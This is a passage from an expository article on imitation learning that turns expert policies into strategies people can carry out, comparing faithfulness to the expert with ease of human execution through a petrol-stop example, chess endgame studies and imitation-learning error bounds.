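# Turning an expert policy into a strategy people can follow: faithfulness and comprehensibility in imitation learning

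## Policies, demonstrations and readable strategies

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state of a task. Computers can find very good policies for board games, planning problems and machine control, but they usually store them in a form nobody can read, such as a neural network or a table with an entry for every position. Imitation learning fits a second policy to a record of what the original, called the expert policy, does. If the second policy has to be a small decision tree, a list of rules or a short program, a person can read it and perhaps use it. But it may depart too far from the expert, or be too long or obscure to follow, and fixing one problem often makes the other worse.

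### A drive with three petrol stops

A driver sets out from town 1, passes through towns 2 and 3, and ends at the coast. At the start the tank holds petrol for one leg. In each town the driver either buys one more leg's worth or drives on, but must buy if the tank is empty. The price is €10 or €20 with equal chance, and the driver learns it only on arrival. Reaching the coast is worth €50, and leftover petrol is worth nothing.

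The state is everything that affects the next decision: the town, the petrol in the tank and the local price. Ten states can arise. There are two actions, buying and driving on. Each purchase gives a negative reward and arrival gives a positive one, and the return is the total reward over one run. If the prices turn out to be €10, €20 and €20, and the driver buys in towns 1 and 3, the return is 50 − 10 − 20 = €20. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the general definition, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. The drive is too short to need a discount, so γ is 1 here.

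An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and for this trip we can calculate it by working backwards from the coast. In town 3, a driver with petrol should drive on. In town 2, a driver with petrol can buy now or reach town 3 empty and pay €15 there on average, so buying makes sense at €10 but not at €20. The average bill from town 2 onwards is therefore €12.50 for a driver who arrives with petrol and €30 for one who arrives without. In town 1, the driver can either buy at the local price and pay an average of €12.50 later, or drive on and pay an average of €30 later. Buying is €7.50 cheaper on average if the local price is €10, and driving on is €2.50 cheaper if it is €20.

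A driver who follows this policy earns €23.75 on average. Buying only when the tank is empty is also a policy, but a driver who follows it earns only €20.

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) applies the same terms, state, action and policy, to planning itself. When someone plans a road trip, the state is what the traveller knows so far, and an action is looking up one more destination. The policy decides what to look up next and when to stop.

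### Learning from recorded decisions

Suppose a computer has worked out the petrol policy and someone wants a readable version. They start with a set of demonstrations, each recording a state and the action the expert took there. In one demonstration, the state is "town 2, one leg of petrol in the tank, €20" and the action is "drive on". One journey supplies three demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count any proficient agent as an expert, including an algorithm. The advantage of a computed expert is that it can supply as many demonstrations as needed.

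The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input and the expert's action is the right answer, much as a photograph and its label would be for a program that learns to recognise animals. Given M demonstrations (sᵢ, aᵢ), the learner looks for the policy f that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/M) Σ ℓ(aᵢ, f(sᵢ))

The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action. With two actions, ℓ can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, in which case the best policy is the one that agrees with the expert most often.

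Demonstrations record which action the expert chose, but not how much the choice mattered. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the learner receives the label "turn right" but no information about how strongly the expert preferred right to left. In town 1, a wrong choice costs €7.50 on a cheap day and €2.50 on an expensive day, but the demonstrations don't record this difference, so a learner trained only on these labels will treat the two mistakes as equal.

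Demonstrations can also miss rare states. The optimal policy drives past cheap petrol in only one state, when it is in town 3 with petrol already in the tank. That state arises only when all three prices are low, which happens on one journey in eight, so five recorded journeys have a slightly better than even chance of missing it. A learner could then fit the policy "buy if the tank is empty or petrol is cheap", match every recorded decision, and still waste €10 on one trip in eight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for machines that act in the physical world, notes more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets.

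How much such a slip matters depends on the task. Imitation normally aims to reproduce the expert's behavior, not improve on it, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require following the expert's exact course while others need only a similar result.

### One policy in three notations

The optimal petrol policy fits into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action:

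- Is the tank empty?
  - Yes: buy.
  - No: is petrol €10 here?
    - No: drive on.
    - Yes: is this town 3?
      - Yes: drive on.
      - No: buy.

Each question is a node, and each end point, where the tree gives an action, is a leaf. A tree's depth is the number of questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf. This tree has four leaves and a depth of three.

An ordered rule list covers the same ground. The reader goes down it and obeys the first rule that applies:

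1. If the tank is empty, buy.
2. If petrol is €20 here, drive on.
3. If this is town 3, drive on.
4. Otherwise, buy.

The meaning of the rules depends partly on their order. If rule 2 came first, a driver with an empty tank in an expensive town would get an impossible instruction.

A logical formula states when to buy and leaves driving on as the default:

buy if (the tank is empty) or (petrol is €10 and this is not town 3)

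Logicians call this pattern disjunctive normal form. It joins conditions into groups with "and", and joins the groups with "or". The conditions are predicates, yes-or-no statements about a state or an action. Skirzyński and colleagues convert a tree to such a formula mechanically, by turning every route that ends in the wanted action into one "and" group. For the tree above, this gives a second group that begins with "the tank is not empty". That condition can be dropped because the first group already covers empty tanks. When a task has more than two actions, the predicates can describe a state and a candidate action together, and the formula picks out the allowed actions.

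All three versions choose the same action in all ten states, so if a driver finds one easier, it is because of the notation. The available predicates also affect how easy a strategy is to follow. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write the chess tactic called a fork as a single rule: make a move after which the moved piece attacks opposing pieces on two different squares. The rule is short because its vocabulary, the full set of available predicates, already contains "attacks". It covers only the positions in which a fork is possible, so a player needs something else for the rest. A program can also include loops and sequences of steps, such as "keep walking until there is a wall ahead".

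### What a person may want from a description

A reader may want to predict the expert, perhaps because they share a road or a factory floor with it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposes a direct test called forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A strategy serves this purpose only to the extent that its actions match the expert's. The policy fitted to five journeys costs its user just €1.25 a trip on average, but anyone who uses it to predict the expert will be wrong whenever petrol is cheap in town 3 and the tank is not empty.

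Another reader wants to check the expert for faults. An inspector of the petrol policy would look for a path through the tree that leads to driving on with an empty tank, and would find that the tree's first question rules this out. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes trees as arguably the easiest readable form to verify. The inspector can also take hours and use a computer. But if the expert has a bizarre habit that the tree omits, the tree will pass inspection even though the expert still has the fault.

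A strategy description can also serve someone who wants to do the task. Skirzyński and colleagues require that people who receive a description can "execute that strategy themselves", and judge descriptions by how much people's decisions improve. Krishnan and colleagues similarly say that a learned game strategy should change how a player understands the game and measurably improve their play. They add that researchers have paid far less attention to whether players understand such strategies than to the algorithms that produce them.

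Carrying out a strategy unaided is the most demanding use of a description, and turning an expert policy into something people can follow mainly means making it usable in that way. People can predict or check decisions one case at a time, with the text in front of them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) set participants tasks of this kind about the preferences of imaginary aliens. With the explanation provided, they had to work out a recommendation, judge whether a given one was consistent with the explanation, or decide whether changing one observation would alter it. Someone acting alone has to recognise the situation, answer every question from what is in view, remember what comes next and do it all again a moment later, in a state that any earlier slip has already changed. A driver can use a rule based on the fuel gauge, but a rule that begins "if the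 expected bill from the next town exceeds €12.50" is no help at the pump, however exact, because the driver can't see that figure. Length alone can also make a strategy hard to follow. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) remarks that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five.

In 1988, the artificial intelligence pioneer Donald Michie defined three levels of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. He called a learning system weak if it only improves its own predictions, strong if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and ultra-strong if it teaches people to perform better than they could by studying the data alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) measures the last level. One group briefly studies examples, another briefly studies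 the machine's explanation, and both then face new cases without seeing the material again. The benefit of the explanation is the second group's average score minus the first's.

People sometimes pass this kind of test. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, participants could not reliably infer a concept from examples, but could apply a machine-learned definition of it to new cases. Ai and colleagues tested explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Language models wrote the explanations and other language models rated them highly, but learners who received them did no better than learners who studied by themselves.

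### Whole policies and single decisions

If a driver asks why the expert bought petrol in town 1, a good answer is that it was cheap and there were two more towns to come. This explains one decision, but it doesn't tell the driver what to do in town 2 at €20. A description of the whole policy covers that case too. It also explains single decisions, since anyone can trace the path through the tree that led to the purchase. Explanations of separate decisions, however, may not add up to a strategy.

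*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the same distinction to sort research on agents that learn from reward by trial and error. First released in 2025, it covers papers up to 2024 and lists 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. Many explanations of single actions are heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the choice. These may help an engineer find a bug, but a player could hardly learn a game from them.

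Readable policies are the largest group among the works on whole policies, with 88 entries. In 54 of these, the agent learns a readable policy directly, while in the other 34 a readable substitute imitates an opaque expert. Decision trees are the most common form, appearing in 27 works, including 17 of the 34 that imitate an expert. Rules appear in 14 works and programs in 8.

The total is slightly inflated because Saulières includes some works only for their form. Four of the ten papers on directly learned trees did not aim for interpretability. Of the 238 works clearly within the field, only 55 ran a user study. Trees are popular with researchers, but this is weak evidence that people can act on the trees they build.

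## Why a faithful description can be useless to people

In the 1980s John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endgames, tried to learn the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight from a tablebase, a complete and error-free table of the best moves for every position. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed it. The table disproved the claim, taught in textbooks since 1851, that the knight's side could hold a draw with the right set-up. But the winning side can need as many as 66 moves just to capture the knight.

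For his test, Roycroft played the bishops from positions that the table listed as wins, against a computer that took its defensive moves from the same table. After studying the endgame for a year, he still could not win some of these positions, as he reported in *Expert against Oracle* (1988).

Roycroft's table was ideal in terms of faithfulness, which is how closely a description matches the expert's actions or results, because the table was the expert policy itself. He also had far more skill and patience than most people who might be given a strategy. His trouble with one very hard endgame shows that even an unlimited supply of correct answers is sometimes not enough, though one person's difficulty doesn't prove that nobody could learn that endgame.

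Jaap van den Herik and I. S. Herschberg, two Dutch computer scientists, tried to turn optimal endgame play into rules so that players would not have to find the patterns themselves. The difficulty remained in 2002, when van den Herik and two colleagues wrote that machine-learning programs produced "many ad hoc recipes" which experts could hardly understand, and that the database itself was a long list of such recipes. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) quotes this verdict and adds that it still held.

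### Where people get stuck

Guid's thesis contains rules for another endgame, the mate with bishop and knight, that a learning program and a chess master worked out together. Guid then reworded the rules as plain instructions for students, but the machine versions are a good example of what students would otherwise have to work with.

One problem is the number of conditions a player has to check. The player tries 11 rules in order, and these use more than a dozen features of the position. The rule for a defending king on the edge of the board has five conditions: the defending king must not get away from the edge, the attacker's knight must stay off the edge, the attacker's king must keep to the more central side, the defender's path to the safe corner must shrink, and it must shrink as much as possible. A rule also applies only if the player can force its goal, so to reach the sixth rule,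 a player has to reject five others and may have to look three moves ahead each time. An older model of the same endgame, which van den Herik built by hand, sorts positions into 28 classes. During a timed game, a player would have to tell the "intermediate class between the large and the middle bishop triangle" apart from neighbouring classes.

Some features are hard for people to see. One of Guid's rules requires drawing a line from the defending king to the exact centre of the board, finding the square on that line nearest the defending king, and measuring the attacking king's distance from that square. A computer does this instantly, but few players would notice the square. The same problem occurs outside games. *The Creative Computer*, by Michie and Rory Johnston (1984), describes an automated steel mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed in 1975. The new design enclosed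 the path of the steel strip, so the operators could no longer see what they were rolling. They also did not fully understand the control programs. They stood back and intervened too late, and output fell below that of mills with traditional controls. Because several things were wrong at once, we can't tell how much of the loss came from hiding the strip.

Even when a feature is visible on the board, the player may need arithmetic to use it. Guid's program measures the defending king's freedom by numbering the diagonals outward from the corner where mate is possible. It multiplies the number of the farthest diagonal the king can reach by eight, then adds the number of squares the king can reach on that diagonal. The rule that uses this figure can apply only when it is below 70. If the farthest diagonal is the eighth, the rule may apply when the king can reach five of its squares (69) but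 not six (70). The player must repeat the calculation for every candidate move, because the aim is to make the figure as small as possible.

Skirzyński and colleagues give the everyday example of an investor who scores each product by a weighted sum: 0.4 times its returns, minus 0.2 times its charges, minus 0.3 times its lock-in period, plus a small bonus if it is linked to the market. With twenty products, the investor has to calculate twenty sums. In their alternative, the investor looks at returns first, which is usually enough to discard most products, and looks up other figures only for the rest.

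A rule can also be easy to apply and still confuse its user, if the user cannot see the purpose of its moves. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson demonstrated an earlier table, with about four million positions of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side can win from almost all of them, and chess masters ordinarily do so against any human defender. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the table and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winnable. According to Michie, players learn never to separate the defending king and rook, but the computer kept separating them. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the only answer available was that it was in the table.

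The winning side's best moves can be just as hard to understand. In one position with king and rook against king, Guid compares a rook move that confines the defending king with a quiet king move. The rook move leads to mate in 11 moves and the king move to mate in 6. The chess master said he would not correct a student who chose the rook move, because it makes progress the student can see.

Memory is the remaining obstacle. In principle, anyone who knows the rules of chess can play queen against rook perfectly by following every line of moves and replies to the end of the game. But short-term memory fails after a few layers, as van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, and most endgame positions are many layers from the end. Printing out the computer's analysis wouldn't help, because the analysis behind one decision could contain a million positions. Michie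 compares this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. A committee found that so many displays and warnings had made it impossible for the operators to work out the right action. People following a strategy don't usually have to take it in all at once like that, but they still have to remember the current subgoal while working out the next move.

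### The return of a strategy as people carry it out

All these obstacles cause mistakes, and the mistakes change what a description ought to maximise. Let J(h) be the expected return of a description h if someone carries it out exactly, and let h̃ be what a particular person actually does when trying to follow h. Writing π* for the expert policy, the total loss splits into two parts:

J(π*) − J(h̃) = [J(π*) − J(h)] + [J(h) − J(h̃)]

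The first bracket is the return lost because the description departs from the expert, and the second is the return lost because the person departs from the description. The second can be negative if people correctly ignore a bad instruction. Imitation learning addresses only the first bracket. For Roycroft, the first bracket was zero because the table was the expert, so the whole loss was in the second. Someone who wants people to do well should therefore choose the h that maximises J(h̃), which may not be the h with the highest J(h).

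An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose one strategy asks 12 questions and earns 100 points if its user answers them all correctly. A simpler one asks 3 questions and earns 92. The user gets any single question wrong 3% of the time, and a run with one or more slips earns 40 points. If the slips are independent, a strategy with n questions and a perfect score of V has an expected return of

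40 + (V − 40) × 0.97ⁿ

The chance of answering 12 questions without a slip is 0.97¹², or about 69%, so the long strategy earns 81.6 points on average. The chance of answering 3 without a slip is about 91%, so the short strategy earns 87.5 on average. Although the long strategy would earn 8 points more if people followed both perfectly, it earns about 6 points less once their slips are counted.

How the two compare depends on how careful the user is:

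| Slips per question | 12-question strategy | 3-question strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 92 |
| 1% | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 3% | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| 10% | 56.9 | 77.9 |

The two strategies do equally well when 60 × (1 − ε)¹² = 52 × (1 − ε)³, where ε is the slip rate. Dividing gives (1 − ε)⁹ = 52/60, so ε is about 1.6%, or one slip in every 63 questions. A practised user might slip less often than that and should have the long strategy, but a beginner would probably slip at least that often.

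How many points a slip loses matters as much as how often people slip. If a run with a slip still earned 80 points instead of 40, the long strategy would score higher at a 3% slip rate, 93.9 to 91.0, and the order would reverse only at about 5.5%. So when slips lose few points, a long and faithful description may be the right choice even for fairly careless people.

The example also treats all questions as equally hard, which Guid's rules suggest is unrealistic. Counting questions is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which ones people get wrong. Suppose one of the three questions in the short strategy involves an obscure feature, and users get it wrong 20% of the time. The short strategy then earns only 79.1 points, less than the strategy with twelve easy questions. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since a person who misunderstands a question will tend to get it wrong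 every time.

Following a strategy also takes time and effort, even for someone who never slips. Skirzyński and colleagues build on a theory called resource-rationality, which they take from Lieder and Griffiths. It scores a strategy by the expected utility of its results minus the expected cost of using it:

RR(h, E, B) = 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t, ρ)]

Here h is the strategy, E is the environment, and B is the person's brain and its limits. The result's value to the person is u, t is when the person stops deliberating, and ρ is the mental resources the strategy uses or blocks until then. The cost is an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could have done with that time and attention. Both averages also depend on what the person knows at the start. The quality of the result depends on B as well as h, so the first term includes the person's slips, and the second includes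 their effort.

The best strategy is the one with the highest average score among those the person can execute:

h* = arg max RR averaged over situations in E, for h in H_B

H_B is the set of strategies that a person with brain B can carry out. A table of four million positions is outside H_B for a player without a computer, however good the table's moves are.

Suppose that users of the two invented strategies make no mistakes, but that the effort of answering each question is equivalent to losing c points. The long strategy is then worth 100 − 12c and the short one 92 − 3c, so the short one is better once c exceeds about 0.89. In practice, c is hard to estimate. An investor may be able to put a price on ten minutes, but it's less clear how a chess player should trade concentration against the chance of winning.

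The way Skirzyński and colleagues apply the formula also differs from the formula itself. Their planning model penalizes each piece of information a person looks up, such as the fees on an investment, but not the effort of working out what to look up next. A policy can therefore be optimal in the model but unusable because its rule for choosing the next step is too complicated. Skirzyński and colleagues say the policies such models produce are very difficult to interpret, and they add a separate step that translates them into flowcharts, which they tested on people.

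### The human window

Donald Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described a "spectrum of equally complete and correct machine representations" of a task that divide the work differently between memory and calculation. At one end is a look-up table, which takes up an enormous amount of memory and needs hardly any calculation. At the other end is a short program that contains only the rules of the game and searches through every continuation. Between them is a narrow band, which Michie called the human window, where both the memory and the calculation are within human capacity.

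Van Emden and Vellino define the window as the overlap of two properties, human-executable and human-intelligible. A program is human-executable if a person could do what it does. Thompson's table meets this condition, because someone could print it like a telephone directory and anybody could look up a position and play the move. But the table is not human-intelligible, because its entries give no reason for any move. The search program is human-intelligible but not human-executable, since a person can easily understand and check it but could never carry it out.

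They then describe two ways of moving towards the middle. One starts from the table and groups together positions that call for the same move, using features that people recognise. The other starts from the search program and divides the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, so that the player only needs to look ahead as far as the next goal. Either method can go wrong. If there are too many stages, for example, each is still easy to understand but nobody can keep track of them all, much as with the 12 questions.

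Michie argued that people must be able to understand and overrule a machine that controls air traffic or a power station, and that some loss of performance is acceptable to make this possible. He expected resistance from what he called the "technomorphic" view, which holds that a machine has far more speed and memory than a brain, so its best method will differ from a person's and programmers have no reason to copy human weaknesses. Michie accepted the premise, and he agreed with the conclusion if the only aim is to use the machine efficiently. He exempted modest tasks from his requirement, since a manager who is happy with a scheduling program has no need to look inside it.

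That exception doesn't help someone who has to carry out the strategy alone, because they can't use a method outside the window, however well it would work on a computer. It is harder to tell whether a given task has a window at all. According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought this had to be settled separately for each task. Two bishops against a knight may have no window, or it may have one that Roycroft did not find in a year.

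### When an explanation made learners worse

Michie did not quantify his window. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) proposed a version called the cognitive window, which has two limits that researchers could in principle quantify. They also asked whether a machine's explanation could do harm, which Muggleton and colleagues had not examined in their 2018 experiment.

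A faithful description can be too hard to learn, because a person has to pick out each rule from all the rules it might have been. Suppose a learner knows p predicates and m templates for combining them, and each template has a conclusion and at most j conditions. Filling a template means choosing a predicate for each place, so there are at most m × pʲ⁺¹ possible rules and at most (m × pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ possible strategies of n rules. With six predicates, two templates and two conditions per rule, that is 432 single rules, about 187,000 pairs and over 80 million sets of three. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates the resulting conjecture that an explanation does harm when learning from it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

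The other limit is that an explanation brings no benefit if following it takes at least as much mental work as a solution that relies on less background knowledge. A player who can find the winning square by trying each one in turn gains nothing from a rule that takes just as long to apply. A rule that breaks the first limit should instead leave people worse off than if they had never seen it.

The main test in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* used the Island Game, which has the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, so participants could not simply use what they already knew. A program had learned a winning strategy as a set of logical rules. Some participants received explanations based on these rules, and others taught themselves. The participants with explanations did better in positions where a player could force a win in two moves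 (p = 0.028), but worse in positions that needed three (p = 0.005). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect.

The harmful result is more surprising than the beneficial one, and better supported. A common and rather strict correction for making two comparisons halves the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. If the published p-values are uncorrected, the harmful result meets this threshold and the beneficial one narrowly misses it. Both results come from small samples. Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no significant effect in either direction, possibly because adults already know how to play.

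It is also unclear why the explanation did harm. A three-move win involves more rules than a two-move win and requires the player to look further ahead. Participants may have failed to learn the strategy, or learned it but made mistakes in using it. A failure to learn would support the limit on learning, while mistakes in use would be closer to the 12-question strategy, where a correct understanding still leads to a poor result. Or the explanation may have distracted people from a simpler method they would have found by themselves.

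The follow-up paper still presents both limits as conjectures. They also depend on who uses the strategy, since rules that overwhelm one group may be manageable for another. A designer can count the predicates and rules in a strategy beforehand, but has to test a group to find out how many it can handle.

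## Deciding which departures from the expert matter

A description simple enough for people to follow will usually get some of the expert's decisions wrong, and its designer can partly choose which ones. Some mistakes are far worse than others, as in town 1 of the petrol drive, so counting them is not enough.

### Agreement, return ratio and value lost

Agreement is the share of states in which a description h picks the expert's action. If π* is the expert policy and d is a distribution over states,

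agreement(h) = P[h(s) = π*(s)], with s drawn from d

The choice of d can change the agreement figure a good deal, so the figure means little unless we know which d was used. For example, the rule "buy only if the tank is empty" departs from the optimal policy in two of the ten states: cheap petrol in town 1, and cheap petrol in town 2 with some still in the tank. If all ten states count equally, agreement is 80%. On the expert's own journeys it is 75%, because the expert often meets those two states. On the journeys of a driver who follows the rule it is 83%, because that driver always reaches town 2 with an empty tank and has to buy anyway.

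The return ratio compares results instead of actions:

return ratio(h) = J(h) / J(π*)

Here J is the average return. The rule earns €20 against the expert's €23.75, a ratio of 84%.

The value lost puts a price on a single decision. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the expert acts from there on, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if someone takes action a first and the expert then takes over. The value lost in state s is

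ℓ(s, h) = V*(s) − Q*(s, h(s))

The value lost by taking the description's choice instead of the expert's is zero wherever the two agree. In town 1, a wrong choice can cost €7.50 or €2.50. The average loss over the states where the two disagree is the value lost per disagreement. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) bases its training method, VIPER, on this quantity. Demonstrations alone don't supply it, but a tablebase or a planning program can, because it has already computed the value of the alternatives.

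### Higher agreement, lower return

In an invented task with ten steps, each correct step earns one point, so the expert scores 10. Description A is wrong on 10% of steps, and each error loses only that step's point. Description B is wrong on 5% of steps, but an error earns no point and ends the run.

A earns 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 points on average. B collects the point for step t only if it has made no error up to and including that step, so its average is

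0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at each step | 90% | 95% |
| Expected disagreements per run | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Average value lost per disagreement | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Return | 9.0 | 7.6 |

B would have to cut its error rate to about 1.9% to match A. In a task of 100 steps, A would score 90 points and B would score 19.

The reason lies in a result that Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, now known as the performance difference lemma. Their version discounts later rewards. For a task with a fixed number of steps T, the form that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves as an exercise is the convenient one:

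J(π*) − J(h) = Σₜ 𝔼[V*ₜ(sₜ) − Q*ₜ(sₜ, h(sₜ))], with sₜ drawn from runs of h

The total loss is the sum of the values lost at each step, averaged over the states reached by following the description. To see why, suppose someone follows the description for the first t decisions and the expert for the rest. The return is the expert's when t = 0 and the description's when t = T. Increasing t by one changes who or what is followed for a single decision, and the return falls on average by the value lost at that decision. These T changes add up to the total loss.

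For B, the chance of reaching step t is 0.95ᵗ⁻¹, the chance of an error there is 0.05, and the error loses the remaining 11 − t points, from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last. Multiplying these three quantities and adding over the ten steps gives 2.4, the gap between 10 and 7.6. The lemma also accounts for the extra cost of the petrol rule. A driver who buys only when the tank is empty departs from the expert once, in town 1 on cheap days. That happens on half of all trips and costs €7.50 each time, so the average extra cost is €3.75 per trip, the difference between €23.75 and €20.

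Bastani and colleagues give a more extreme case with two candidate policies. One disagrees with the expert on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, but it earns nothing. The other disagrees on a large share of steps however long the task is, yet it earns within one point of the expert's total. Anyone choosing the policy that agrees with the expert more often would pick the one that earns nothing. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if failing to take the expert's action there loses all later reward. B's task consists entirely of critical states, while A's has none.

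### How errors build up over a long run

A designer who has only demonstrations can measure agreement on the expert's states but not on the description's. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much can go wrong in that situation. Suppose each step can lose at most one point, and the description disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. Then

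J(h) ≥ J(π*) − T²ε

The chance of at least one error in T steps is at most Tε, and in the worst case a single error spoils the entire run. B behaves much like this worst case, losing about ε × T(T + 1)/2 points for small error rates, which grows with the square of the run's length. A loses only Tε. The bound can't distinguish them because it depends on the description only through ε. It allows A to lose up to 10 points and B up to 5, although B actually loses more.

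Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, obtain a better bound by measuring ε on the states the description reaches. If no single wrong action can lose more than u,

J(h) ≥ J(π*) − uTε

For A, u is 1 and the bound is exact. For B, u is 10 and the bound is a loss of 4 points, while the true loss is 2.4. The bound therefore depends largely on whether the expert could recover from the description's mistakes. If the expert would be back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, but if one mistake can ruin the run, u grows with T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

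Their procedure, DAgger, asks the expert to label states that the learner reaches, and it comes with this guarantee:

J(h) ≥ J(π*) − uTε_N − (a constant that does not grow with T)

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best policy in the learner's class on all the states gathered over N rounds. The guarantee is that one of the N policies is good, though not necessarily the last. It requires an expert who can label any state, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and, in its simplest form, unlimited runs in each round. The loss must also be strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Bastani and colleagues point out that the loss for decision trees is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't formally cover the most popular kind of readable policy.

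In practice the approach still seems to help. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 policies to neural-network experts, using trees, linear rules and small neural networks. Plain copying did worse than DAgger on simple control tasks and simulated robots. On Atari games, a variant that gives more weight to states where a wrong action could lose a lot did best. The fitted policies almost always matched their experts on the simple tasks but on average fell short on the robots and games, even with the best training procedure.

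### Errors that no training can remove

Some shortfalls of this kind come from limiting the size of the description. A decision tree with questions about the tank, the price and the town needs four leaves to reproduce the petrol policy. The best tree with three leaves is "buy if the tank is empty or petrol is cheap", which loses €1.25 a trip. The best with two leaves is "buy only if the tank is empty", which loses €3.75 a trip. A learner limited to two leaves would lose at least that much, however many journeys it observed.

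*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this misspecification error and separates it from the errors caused by incomplete search and too few demonstrations. More computation and more data reduce those two errors, but misspecification error depends only on the expert and the class of policies the learner may choose from. In DAgger's guarantee, it is part of ε_N, which stays above zero if no policy in the class can match the expert. This is normal for readable descriptions, because designers restrict the class on purpose.

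Theory from before 2025 mostly assumed that the class contains the expert, and the assumption makes a large difference. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a result by Foster and colleagues. If the class contains the expert, and the learner picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability, then the guaranteed accuracy improves with more demonstrations and need not worsen as runs get longer. The old worry about growth with the square of T is then too pessimistic. But if the expert lies outside the class, the length of the run matters again. Their guarantees take the form

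D²(h, π*) ≤ C × min D²(g, π*) + (an error that shrinks with more data)

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two policies differ in the complete runs they produce, and the minimum is over all policies g in the class. C is the factor by which a training method can multiply the unavoidable error. For any method that copies the expert step by step, C grows at least in proportion to T in the worst case, even with unlimited data. A method that compares whole runs keeps C constant, but it needs an impractical amount of computation for large classes. For a short list of candidate descriptions, it can compare every pair.

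The worst case comes from contrived tasks built by Rohatgi and colleagues, in which the best available policy is within a squared distance of 2⁻ᵀ of the expert and the policies have separate parameters for every step. It doesn't show that a small tree for a real game will be T times worse than it could be. A more immediate problem is that the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action, is infinite if that probability is zero. If a tree names one action per leaf, its loss becomes infinite the first time it disagrees with the expert.

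The description has to make some mistakes, so it should make ones that do little harm. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner can identify these only by acting in the task. Their method does this, and it avoids losses that grow with the square of the horizon T if, at the states the expert visits, the policy class always contains a policy that improves on the current one almost as much as the best possible actions would. Without some such condition, there may be no efficient method. They cite a construction by Jia and colleagues in which finding a good policy among C candidates takes on the order of C queries, even if the learner can ask the expert for the value of any action. That many queries is practical for fifty candidates but not for the tens of millions that a modest set of predicates can generate.

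The best small description may also follow a different route from the expert's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot learning basketball from a player who dunks. If the robot can't jump high enough, practising the last part of a dunk is wasted effort, and it should learn a layup instead. In maze and locomotion experiments, they found that learners did better when practice started from states they could reach. Similarly, the rook move that Guid's chess master would not correct keeps the student in positions the student can handle, which a learner trained only on the quickest mates would never see.

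### Strategies that cover only some states

A description can also give no instruction where it has no good one. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that can stop instead of acting. It is trained in one environment and used in another, and the expert may not be among the policies it can represent. Stopping unnecessarily a little more often in the training environment can greatly reduce the risk of stopping too late in the new one. The analysis counts a run as a failure if the policy departs from the expert at any point. A fails on 65% of runs and B on 40%, so B again scores better on this measure although it earns less.

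For chess strategies that apply only in certain positions, Krishnan and colleagues define two measures. P is a set of positions with recorded moves, and P_A is the part of it where the strategy σ applies:

coverage(σ) = |P_A| / |P|

divergence(σ) = (1/|P_A|) Σ Σ σ(a₂|s) d(s, a₁, a₂)

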